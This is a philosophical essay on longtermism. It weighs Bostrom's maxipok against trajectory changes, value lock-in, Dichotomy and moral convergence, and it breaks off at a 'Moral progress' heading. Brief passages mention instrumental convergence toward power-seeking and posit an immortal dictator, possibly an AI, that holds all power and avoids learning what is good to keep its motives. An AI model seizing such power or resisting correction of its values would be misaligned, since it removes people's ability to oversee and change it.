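# Value lock-in, value convergence and the case for reducing existential risk

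## The existential-risk argument and what it assumes about values

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. To show how long that future could be, the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that our species is about 300,000 years old, that a typical species lasts roughly a million years, and that the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on that future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. Both views have followers in effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others.

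Many longtermists conclude that we should prevent existential catastrophe, most obviously human extinction, before trying to improve the future in other ways. Part of the case rests on physics and arithmetic. The rest depends on what the people (or other beings) who inherit the future will care about, whether they will come to agree, and whether anything we do about values now could still matter in a million years.

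William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, put the case for longtermism to a general audience in three claims: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant (2023), in a review titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objected that nothing about priorities follows from these claims. The same claims are true of philosophers, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The three claims don't include a comparison of the amounts of good at stake, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had supplied almost two decades earlier.

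### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, so each second by which humanity puts off settling it forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. (A higher estimate, around 10²⁹ lives per second, assumes that computers built around stars could run human minds.)

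Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or avoid would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being.

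One need not be a utilitarian to accept this. It is enough to hold that goods mostly add up across people and do not lose value merely because they come later. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argued that strong longtermism, at least, follows from a much broader set of moral and empirical views than Bostrom used. The conclusion weakens on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist, so the absence of people who never come to exist is no loss. On that view, the loss from extinction is that everyone alive would lose about 40 years of life. Bostrom put such a loss in the same range as world poverty or disease, unless some people now living could expect to share in the settlement of space.

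Bostrom also assumes that the lives at stake would be worth living. This is an assumption about what future people will do with their power, rather than about what is good. He called it weak because people commonly think that most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But a civilisation able to give everyone a decent life might use its resources for something else. Minimally favourable conditions are also a low bar, and a count of lives treats a supercluster full of lives barely worth living as the same success as one full of splendid lives. If splendid lives are worth many times more, what the survivors care about could matter as much as whether anyone survives. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use "astronomical waste" for this wider loss, from an expansion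 that fails or goes wrong rather than one that comes late.

### Catastrophe without extinction

On Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or if something drastically and permanently destroys its potential to develop in desirable ways.

Tyranny shows why the definition needs both. In *Existential risks* (2002), Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable", though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, counts a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes as an existential catastrophe. This regime differs from the ten-year Reich only in how long it lasts. Humanity need not die out under it, and the population might even be larger than today's, but it would have lost any chance of something better.

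Bostrom used the size of the possible loss to derive a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. The rule divides futures into only two groups, so its implications depend heavily on where the line is drawn. Ord suggests that a future counts as a catastrophe only if it keeps about a tenth of its potential value or less. On that reading, a future that achieves half its potential value is OK, even though the loss is as large as the expected loss from tossing a coin between extinction and the best future available.

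### The argument in steps

The case for putting existential risk first runs roughly as follows.

1. The future could be vast. (This is a claim about physics and risk.)
2. If civilisation avoids existential catastrophe, its future will be very valuable. (This depends on claims about values.)
3. Only existential catastrophe changes the value of the future lastingly and by much. (This too depends on claims about values.)
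4. So people who want to do the most good, impartially, should put reducing existential risk first.

One can dispute the vastness of the future without mentioning values. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, pointed out that humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years only if the risk of extinction falls to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. If Thorstad is right, we can expect a vast future only if the risk falls enormously and stays low, and preventing a catastrophe this century is worth much less than Bostrom's figures suggest. But a shorter future also reduces the value of improving it in other ways, so this objection does little to settle whether reducing existential risk should come first among long-term aims.

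The claim that survival makes the future very valuable can mean two things. It may mean only that survival is much better than extinction, and for that, worthwhile lives in large numbers are enough. A follower of maxipok needs more. To ignore the differences among surviving futures one has to think them small, and a natural reason for thinking so is that the survivors will work out what is good, come to agree on it, and act accordingly. That is a bold forecast about values. (The claim known as Dichotomy, that futures cluster at near-zero or very high value, would do the same job, and has other defences besides this forecast.)

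The example of permanent tyranny creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks that only catastrophes have lasting effects. If a terrible regime could last for ever, it is hard to see why a mediocre one could not. People living under a mediocre regime might fix its faults, but only if they saw them as faults. Beckstead (2013) made the general point in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that future people can usually fix the problems we leave behind, but may not agree that they are problems if their values have changed.

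### Trajectory changes

Beckstead accepted that the far future matters overwhelmingly but denied that maxipok follows. An existential risk of 10 per cent takes 10 per cent off the expected value of the future. Any other change of the same size to that value would matter just as much, for better or worse. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might raise the future's value by a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth, even if it did not make extinction less likely. The effect could be passed on through social norms, political systems and other traditions. Preventing a catastrophe would achieve far more, but the smaller change might be much easier to bring about.

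Beckstead called such shifts trajectory changes, and counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case. The term is more useful if it covers only lasting changes in how good the future is that come about in other ways, because one can then ask whether any of them rivals existential risk reduction in importance. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb was important but does not qualify, because somebody else would have invented it later. The US Constitution is a better candidate, because the men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to change.

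Ord plots the value that humanity achieves at each moment against time. The area under the curve, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future. It equals the average height multiplied by the duration, or V = v̄τ. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left, so that everything arrives sooner. An "enhancement" stretches the curve upwards, making every later moment better by the same proportion.

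Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the dangers of the near future, and that some policy raises this to 81 per cent. The expected value of the future then rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.25 per cent. A change in humanity's values that made every later moment 1.25 per cent better would be worth exactly as much. An advancement, which brings all progress forward in time, is worth much less. If humanity has a million years ahead of it and spends most of them at a high, steady level of value, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord's framework therefore supports Bostrom's preference for safety over speed, but it also implies that improving humanity's values can be worth as much as improving its chance of survival.

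For Ord, a true enhancement is an improvement that would never have happened otherwise. Most improvements fail that test because someone would have made them later. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes it easily, since the loss is irreversible by definition, so Ord does not conclude that enhancements are as promising as existential risk reduction. He thinks the enhancements most likely to pass are those made before some kind of lock-in, such as improvements to humanity's guiding values made before those values become fixed.

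Sometimes the two aims conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the world government, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95, because the extra safety adds one point and the poorer trajectory takes away five. A follower of maxipok would still accept it. One could avoid that result by doubting that the authoritarian control would last, but then the defence of maxipok depends on a prediction about how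 institutions and values behave over very long periods.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill has a simple way of assessing such changes, which *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) connects to a formal theory of value. When an action brings about a state of affairs, the significance of that state is the average value it adds per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is the share of this that would not have come about without the action. The value of the action is the product of the three.

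Suppose campaigners establish a norm that makes the world better by 10 units a year and lasts for 1,000 years. Without them, other people would have established it a century later, and it would have ended on the same date. The campaigners are responsible for 100 of the 1,000 years, a contingency of 10 per cent, so they add 10 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units. Now suppose someone argues for including a clause in the founding charter of a permanent institution. The clause is worth only 1 unit a year but lasts a million years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the drafters would have left it out for good if nobody had argued for it. Arguing for it is worth 1 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 units. MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework as a heuristic and accept that it will sometimes capture only part of what matters about an event.

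Plant finds no historical example in MacAskill's book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that convincingly meets all three criteria. MacAskill's fullest example is the abolition of slavery, which he says might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant finds this hard to believe, because in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which Plant thinks is a generous estimate, that is 0.03 per cent of a million years. Plant also asks why we should expect to succeed where earlier generations failed. MacAskill replies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can, may make this an unusually malleable time. Plant thinks this sounds like special pleading. Abolition is weak evidence for influence lasting a million years,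 but past cases could not settle the question alone, because nothing people have done has yet had that long to last.

### Convergence, lock-in, drift and washing out

These arguments use four notions that are easy to confuse. Moral convergence happens when the moral views of different people or societies become more alike, over time or on reflection. If people converge on the right views and act on them, survival might be nearly all that we need to secure. Value lock-in happens when the values of those with power, good or bad, become so fixed that later change is very unlikely. Values drift when they change in ways that nobody chose and that their earlier holders would not endorse. Anyone who expects our own values to endure as long as we avoid catastrophe is assuming that they will drift little. An action's expected effects wash out when they fade or cancel over time. These processes can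 occur together. A civilisation might converge on a bad view and lock it in, or its values might drift so far that every present effort to improve them washes out.

In the literature on AI, "instrumental convergence" is Bostrom's thesis that certain means, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This differs from moral convergence because the agents come to want the same means while their final goals stay as different as before. Wanting the same means can also cause conflict, as when two generals fight because they both want the same hill.

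Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. How far an agent will go for power likewise depends on what else it values.

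## All-or-nothing futures: the claim that survival is either near-best or nearly worthless

Maxipok makes sense if all futures that avoid existential catastrophe are about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that these futures probably differ a great deal in value, and that some of the best ways to improve the long-term future therefore do little to prevent catastrophe.

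### Existential impact and trajectory impact

They begin by splitting the impact of an action into two parts:

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action, and b is a baseline in which one wastes the time or money that x would have taken. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if one does x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the corresponding values under the baseline. ΔEVx is the amount by which x raises the future's expected value.

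If a catastrophe is worth zero, the future has an expected value of PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. The difference between the two can be written as (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb). MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the second term its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

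In their example of the strong world government, let Kb be 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the net loss is 0.04. Forming the government would be better only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi also use the split to restate maxipok as a claim that could be true or false: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90 per cent of the greatest impact possible, and "close to near-best" 88 per cent. So one can accept maxipok and still believe in trajectory changes, as long as the best actions overall are always among the best at reducing existential risk.

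### How Dichotomy would support maxipok

Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, there is a good chance that human-originating intelligent life will make almost no difference to the value of the universe, a good chance that it will make a very large difference, and little chance of anything in between.

To get from there to maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions they consider fairly innocuous. One is that we can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the lower cluster. The other is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Kx is then nearly the same for every action, so trajectory impact almost disappears, leaving only existential impact.

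The assumption about differences within a cluster requires the upper cluster to be narrow compared with what we could gain by reducing risk, which may be a small fraction of the gap between survival and catastrophe. Suppose that all surviving futures are worth between 98 and 100, and that the best available policy cuts existential risk by one percentage point. The policy adds about one point of expected value, whereas moving surviving futures from 98 to 100 would add almost two, even though the cluster is narrow compared with the gap between survival and catastrophe.

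In a reply to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that his concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, a condition close to Dichotomy. He thought it less useful if many roughly equally likely scenarios vary continuously in how good they are. He also allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

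Dichotomy seems false at first sight. A dictator of a permanent world regime might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the future would be correspondingly good or bad. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy therefore has to explain why almost no futures would fall between near-best and nearly worthless.

### A wide basin of attraction

Bostrom mentioned one possible explanation, that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. They compare it to how an object passing a planet either escapes the planet's gravity or gets pulled into orbit or onto the surface. Similarly, civilisations above some ethical threshold might improve until they were near-best,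 while those below it might decline until they were worth almost nothing.

This might happen because people eventually work out what is right and do it. Surviving civilisations would also differ little from one another if cultural evolution pushed them all strongly towards the same flawed society.

MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample is a world in which a single immortal dictator, perhaps an AI or a human mind running on a computer, holds all the power. The dictator would not have to compete with anyone, so cultural evolution would exert no pressure. The dictator also might not come to value what is good, because it is possible to learn what is good and not care. If learning it would unavoidably change the dictator's motives, a dictator who liked their current motives could avoid learning it.

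This shows that not every survivor has to converge, but Dichotomy is compatible with many dictatorships, because one that produced almost nothing of value would itself be an existential catastrophe and so belong in the lower cluster. Dictators with mixed aims are harder to reconcile with Dichotomy. They might spend a third of their resources on something excellent and the rest on monuments to themselves.

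Convergence could also fail without a dictator. People might get morality wrong, get it right but prefer their own interests, or be constrained by earlier decisions. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary pressure would overcome these obstacles, because people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it. Whether reflection or great wealth would lead people to the right view is a separate question, but the all-or-nothing claim requires nearly everyone who survives to reach it.

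### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if a near-best future were easy to reach. It might be easy if there were an upper limit to how good a future can be. One such view is bounded total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

where vᵢ(o) is the well-being of individual i in that outcome (zero if i never exists) and f is a function that always rises but never passes some limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an example. It has a limit of 1, and tanh(3) is already about 0.995. A civilisation with a total well-being of 3, on a suitable scale, would thus be so close to the ceiling that making it ten times larger would add only half a per cent to its value.

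*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the appeal of this view with a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live much as they like. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth's environment has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

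That intuition does not show that the common-sense utopia is near-best. If extinction is worth zero, someone who refuses the gamble need only think that the best possible future is less than a thousand times as good as the utopia. It could still be a hundred times as good, in which case a civilisation that settled for the utopia would miss 99 per cent of the possible value. To show that the utopia is near-best, one would have to refuse the gamble even when the chance of the better future was about 90 per cent.

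Another attraction of a ceiling on value is that it blocks some paradoxes about tiny chances of enormous prizes. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximised expected value would pay any finite price to play. If value has a limit, then for any given price there is a probability so small that no prize at those odds is worth paying it for.

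To support Dichotomy, though, the ceiling would have to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. But if it is so low that the world is already close to it, a long future can add little value, and the case for strong longtermism based on that added value disappears.

A ceiling also makes the value of our actions depend on distant populations. If f applies to all the well-being there has ever been or will be, then what we should do today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many flourishing alien civilisations exist. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. This dependence also undermines the defence of Dichotomy. If the universe contains a great deal of well-being elsewhere, humanity's contribution moves the total along only a short stretch of the curve, which is almost straight because the curve is smooth.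 A human future with twice the well-being would then make about twice the difference, as it would if value had no limit. Dichotomy concerns the difference humanity makes, so a ceiling on the value of the whole universe need not make human futures cluster.

The remaining problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. In one thought experiment, all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone offers a gamble in which civilisation has a probability p of ending painlessly before any of this happens, and otherwise the hell will be ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, one should accept only if p is more than 0.9. (*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as p below 0.1, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that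 badness grows in proportion to size, even though a utopia ten times as large does not seem ten times as good.

If so, bad futures could range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad without clustering anywhere, and making some of them less bad might be the best thing to do. Survival itself might even have negative expected value. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as a future can be, the worst use of all those systems would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of more than one in 10²² of that outcome would then outweigh everything good about surviving. People who believed this might try to bring about human extinction, the opposite of what Bostrom recommends.

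On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a commenter called simon doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living. simon argued that people who would rather die than go on could end their lives, so large populations of them should be very unlikely, except where someone creates the suffering as a threat against altruists. This is some reason to think hellish futures improbable, but "very unlikely" implies a probability far higher than one in 10²². A defender of the ceiling would do better to argue that badness has a floor too, and to explain why ten hells are not much worse than one.

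### When the best is far better than the rest

Dichotomy might hold even without convergence or a ceiling, if the best use of resources were vastly better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made almost anything else would have a future worth almost nothing compared with one that made valorium, however pleasant that future seemed to the people in it.

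They call this claim "extremity of the best" and give it a numerical form. It concerns the ways future people are likely to use resources if there is no near-term extinction. It leaves out uses that do no good and those at or near the top. The claim is that the average value per unit of resources for the rest is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the very best.

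The claim that survival is either near-best or nearly worthless depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the likely ones. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that isn't enough to support the claim, because future people won't choose arrangements at random. Almost every way of arranging metal and rubber fails to make a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. A "heavy tail" in the distribution of value, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, isn't enough either, because how much better the best uses are depends on how thick the tail is and where physical limits cut it off.

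Some evidence comes from descriptions of intense experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that one could give ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy. Taken literally, and counting "a few seconds" as five, this makes each of those seconds about 60 million times as valuable as a second of ordinary life. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That fits a heavy tail, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, and Russell's and Dostoevsky's remarks are not measurements.

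Research on perception points the other way. By the Weber–Fechner law, sensation grows logarithmically with the stimulus, so each doubling adds the same amount. Perceptions of light, sound and weight roughly follow this law, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. If so, devoting more resources to pleasure would bring rapidly diminishing returns. But even if the law holds within each kind of experience, some kinds could be far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but both may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

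MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two options. The first is ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of their lives. The second is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. In a version without risk, the second option is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. They think the first option is either better in both cases or at least not clearly worse. If it is better, the best possible experience is at most about a thousand times as good as the best that people have now.

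This is weaker evidence against extremity of the best than it may appear, because the comparison starts from the best moments of a human life, while extremity of the best starts from the average of ordinary uses. If your best moments are 50 times as good as an average one, and the best possible experience is 50 times as good again, you would be right to take the guaranteed ten years, even though the best possible experience would be 2,500 times as good as the average one.

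Human preferences may be a poor guide. People did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its future offspring by being killed in a few minutes, and nothing could benefit it as much in that time. This may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Other kinds of beings might have joys as intense as our worst pains. If pleasure isn't the only good, it is also unclear what units to measure value in. For example, it is hard to say whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be a thousand times as valuable as somebody enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about extremity of the best, which seems right.

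### Dividing up the future

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, Dichotomy could still fail, because different groups might control different parts of the future. Some might make valorium while others build temples or mansions. The future's value would then depend on how much of it the valorium makers controlled, and could be anything from almost zero to the maximum.

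The shares matter a great deal if we can influence them. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and groups making valorium will control 30 per cent of all resources if it survives. Let a future devoted entirely to valorium be worth 1, and everything else zero. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to expected value. Raising the valorium-makers' share by one percentage point adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, three times as much. The change in shares is pure trajectory impact, because it does not change the chance of catastrophe.

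Division is also a problem for the basin of attraction, since some groups might fall outside it. Individuals can also split their resources among their own interests, what is good, and what they wrongly believe to be good. Division is less of a problem if value has a low ceiling, because a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this works only if the other groups don't use their shares to produce something terrible.

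simon suggested that division might actually support Dichotomy, if there were enough groups. With vast numbers of territories, some would turn out well and others badly, and the differences would average out. Most surviving futures would have about the same total value, which nobody could do much to change, so the most important thing would be for humanity to last until the division took place. simon agreed that with only a few groups, helping the valorium-makers might do more good than reducing existential risk.

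Averaging does make the overall outcome less variable, but how much depends on how independently the groups develop. If 10,000 territories turn out well or badly independently of one another, their average varies only a hundredth as much as a single territory does. But groups from the same civilisation would probably share some of its values, and might have to follow the same rules for settlement. A change in those shared values or rules would affect all the groups, however many there were. So simon's argument requires the groups to be numerous and also little influenced by their common origin.

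### Uncertainty and the problem of comparing theories

We don't know whether surviving civilisations converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best uses of resources are than other uses. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of their paper, that this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. If some plausible theories put futures into two clusters and others spread them out, averaging over the theories puts a fair amount of probability in the middle.

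This works only if the theories agree about how much is at stake. If the best futures are vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the average even if they are improbable. Someone might argue, for example, that without a wide basin of attraction there would be no objective moral truths, and that nothing would then matter as much. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such truths could exist even without a wide basin, because future people might ignore them or deliberately avoid learning them. simon also rejected the idea that less would be at stake, since many philosophers who deny that objective moral truths exist still think helping the poor matters just as much.

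Comparing the stakes across theories requires a common scale, and philosophers do not agree on one. One method assumes that all theories give the same value to the best possible outcome, measured from zero. Another assumes that they give the same value to the difference between two specified outcomes, such as the actual world and an otherwise identical world in which somebody stubs a toe today. MacAskill and Assadi consider five such methods. None of them makes the best futures more valuable with a low ceiling on value than without one, so a ceiling gets no extra weight in the average.

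Estimates of the extremity of the best depend on how value is compared across theories. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which the best use of resources is 10 times as good as an ordinary use, and 10 per cent confident in one on which it is 1,000 times as good. If both theories assign an ordinary use a value of 1, the best use has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, and an ordinary use is worth less than 1 per cent of that. If instead both theories assign the best use a value of 100, an ordinary use is worth 10 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second. Its expected value is about 9, or 9 per cent of the best. The same beliefs therefore produce a gap between best and ordinary that is about ten times as large in the first calculation as in the second.

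MacAskill and Assadi distrust the methods that favour extremity of the best, because they can lead to fanaticism, in which the most extreme possibilities determine every decision. If a theory on which the best use is 1,000 times as good deserves this extra weight, so does one on which it is 100,000 times as good, unless we are at least a hundred times less confident in it. The same applies to even more extreme theories, and it seems unreasonable for our confidence to fall so quickly. If it doesn't, the expected value of the best use grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. This is a good reason to be suspicious of these methods, but it doesn't show which method is correct. The division of resources is a stronger argument against Dichotomy, because it allows for middling futures even if the best use is a million times better than the rest.

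### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some readers of *Beyond Existential Risk* thought that it had attacked something stronger than Bostrom's rule, maxipok. *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* argued that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false. Bostrom himself called it at best a rule of thumb. Such a rule should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might use. Cotton-Barratt used the term "strong maxipok" for a different claim, that almost everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. Unlike a heuristic, this claim can be false, and Cotton-Barratt thinks it may be.

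This has some merit. A single case where a rule fails doesn't show that people would do better without it. Maxipok also has practical advantages, since rival governments could probably agree more easily on not destroying the world than on what it should be like. Cotton-Barratt objected that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other priorities without showing that pursuing them would do more good than following maxipok.

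*Against Maxipok* proposes replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. It suggests, for example, writing renewal requirements into major treaties, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and keeping would-be dictators away from the design of lasting institutions. Applying the 0.1 per cent test requires estimating effects on the whole future, the sort of calculation a rule of thumb is supposed to spare us. But maxipok requires difficult estimates too. One reader of the paper objected that we don't even know whether slowing AI development or pressing on with it would reduce existential risk.

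Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, which concerns lock-ins that would have predictable long-term effects and move us away from the best outcomes. Perhaps most of these would leave a future less than 10 per cent as good as the one we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so a follower of maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt thought there were exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

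The weaker claim is easier to believe, and might be enough for a rule of thumb. But it is hard to see why most harmful lock-ins would be so destructive unless the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, and even then a good group could keep a substantial share of those resources. The claim is also about most lock-ins, but priorities should depend on which ones we can influence. If the few that leave half the value are the easiest to prevent or improve, people who care about the long-term future should devote much of their effort to those. The strong world government, which would leave 95 per cent of the future's value intact, is also one of the milder lock-ins.

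## Convergence through moral reflection

Even if near-best futures are rare among the possible ones, people might reach one by agreeing on what it would look like and working towards it. Who controlled which galaxies would then matter much less, because every group would use its share well.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill conclude in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that such agreement is unlikely, though many people seem to expect it. In Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill wrote that he was surprised how many people think a near-best future would have a good chance even if one person ruled the world. Some of them don't even believe in objective moral truths.

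### What would have to converge

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. It means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it.

Any of the three parts can be missing. Everyone might agree on a mistake, or everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before. Or a few people might discover the truth and devote their lives to it while most of the powerful did neither. (Much would then depend on whether the few could bargain with the rest.)

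Philosophers who discuss convergence usually leave out motivation. *An Alternative to Relativism* describes as common sense a view it calls "convergentism", on which moral beliefs can be true or false, true ones are true for everybody, and we would all converge on the truth under ideal conditions for finding it. Someone could accept this view and still expect a dismal future, because conditions may never be ideal and people may not act on their moral beliefs.

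WAM-convergence requires a desire for the good *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever is in fact best. Suppose Alice gives a tenth of her income to people in extreme poverty because she thinks nothing else would do as much good. She then learns that another cause would do far more. If she wants the good *de dicto*, she switches. If she keeps giving as before, she cares about helping the poor in particular, which philosophers would call wanting the good *de re*. People with this second kind of motive will produce the best future only if the things they already care about happen to be the right ones, and they have no particular reason to check.

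"Reasonably good conditions" are those in which nothing prevents well-motivated people from succeeding. For example, humanity must not have gone extinct, and earlier generations must not have locked in decisions that rule out the best futures. So even if WAM-convergence would happen under reasonably good conditions, the future could still go badly if those conditions never arise.

The amount of moral agreement needed depends on how easily a future can lose most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, people who agree about slavery and poverty but disagree about the treatment of digital minds could still bring about a future much worse than it might have been.

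### Present agreement

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their apparent moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better information might therefore remove much of the remaining disagreement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while wanting them for different reasons. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, but both want to cure diseases. Advanced technology, however, would let each group pursue its own ideal much further. The hedonist's ideal life might become an unchanging state of bliss with hardly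 any desires, and a preference theorist might see little value in that. The two groups could work together for centuries before pursuing the best future for one would rule out the best future for the other.

People also have reasons to conform. Someone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. In the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the US government pressed the Church hard to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The change of belief may well be sincere, but it is stronger evidence of the US government's power than of where moral reflection leads.

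Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. A one-degree difference in direction puts them about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

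This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, but two people walking down opposite sides of a valley get closer with every step. So the comparison shows that present agreement is poor evidence of future agreement, but it doesn't show that people will diverge. That depends on whether anything brings their moral views together, such as moral facts that people can detect or arguments that persuade nearly everyone.

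### Moral progress

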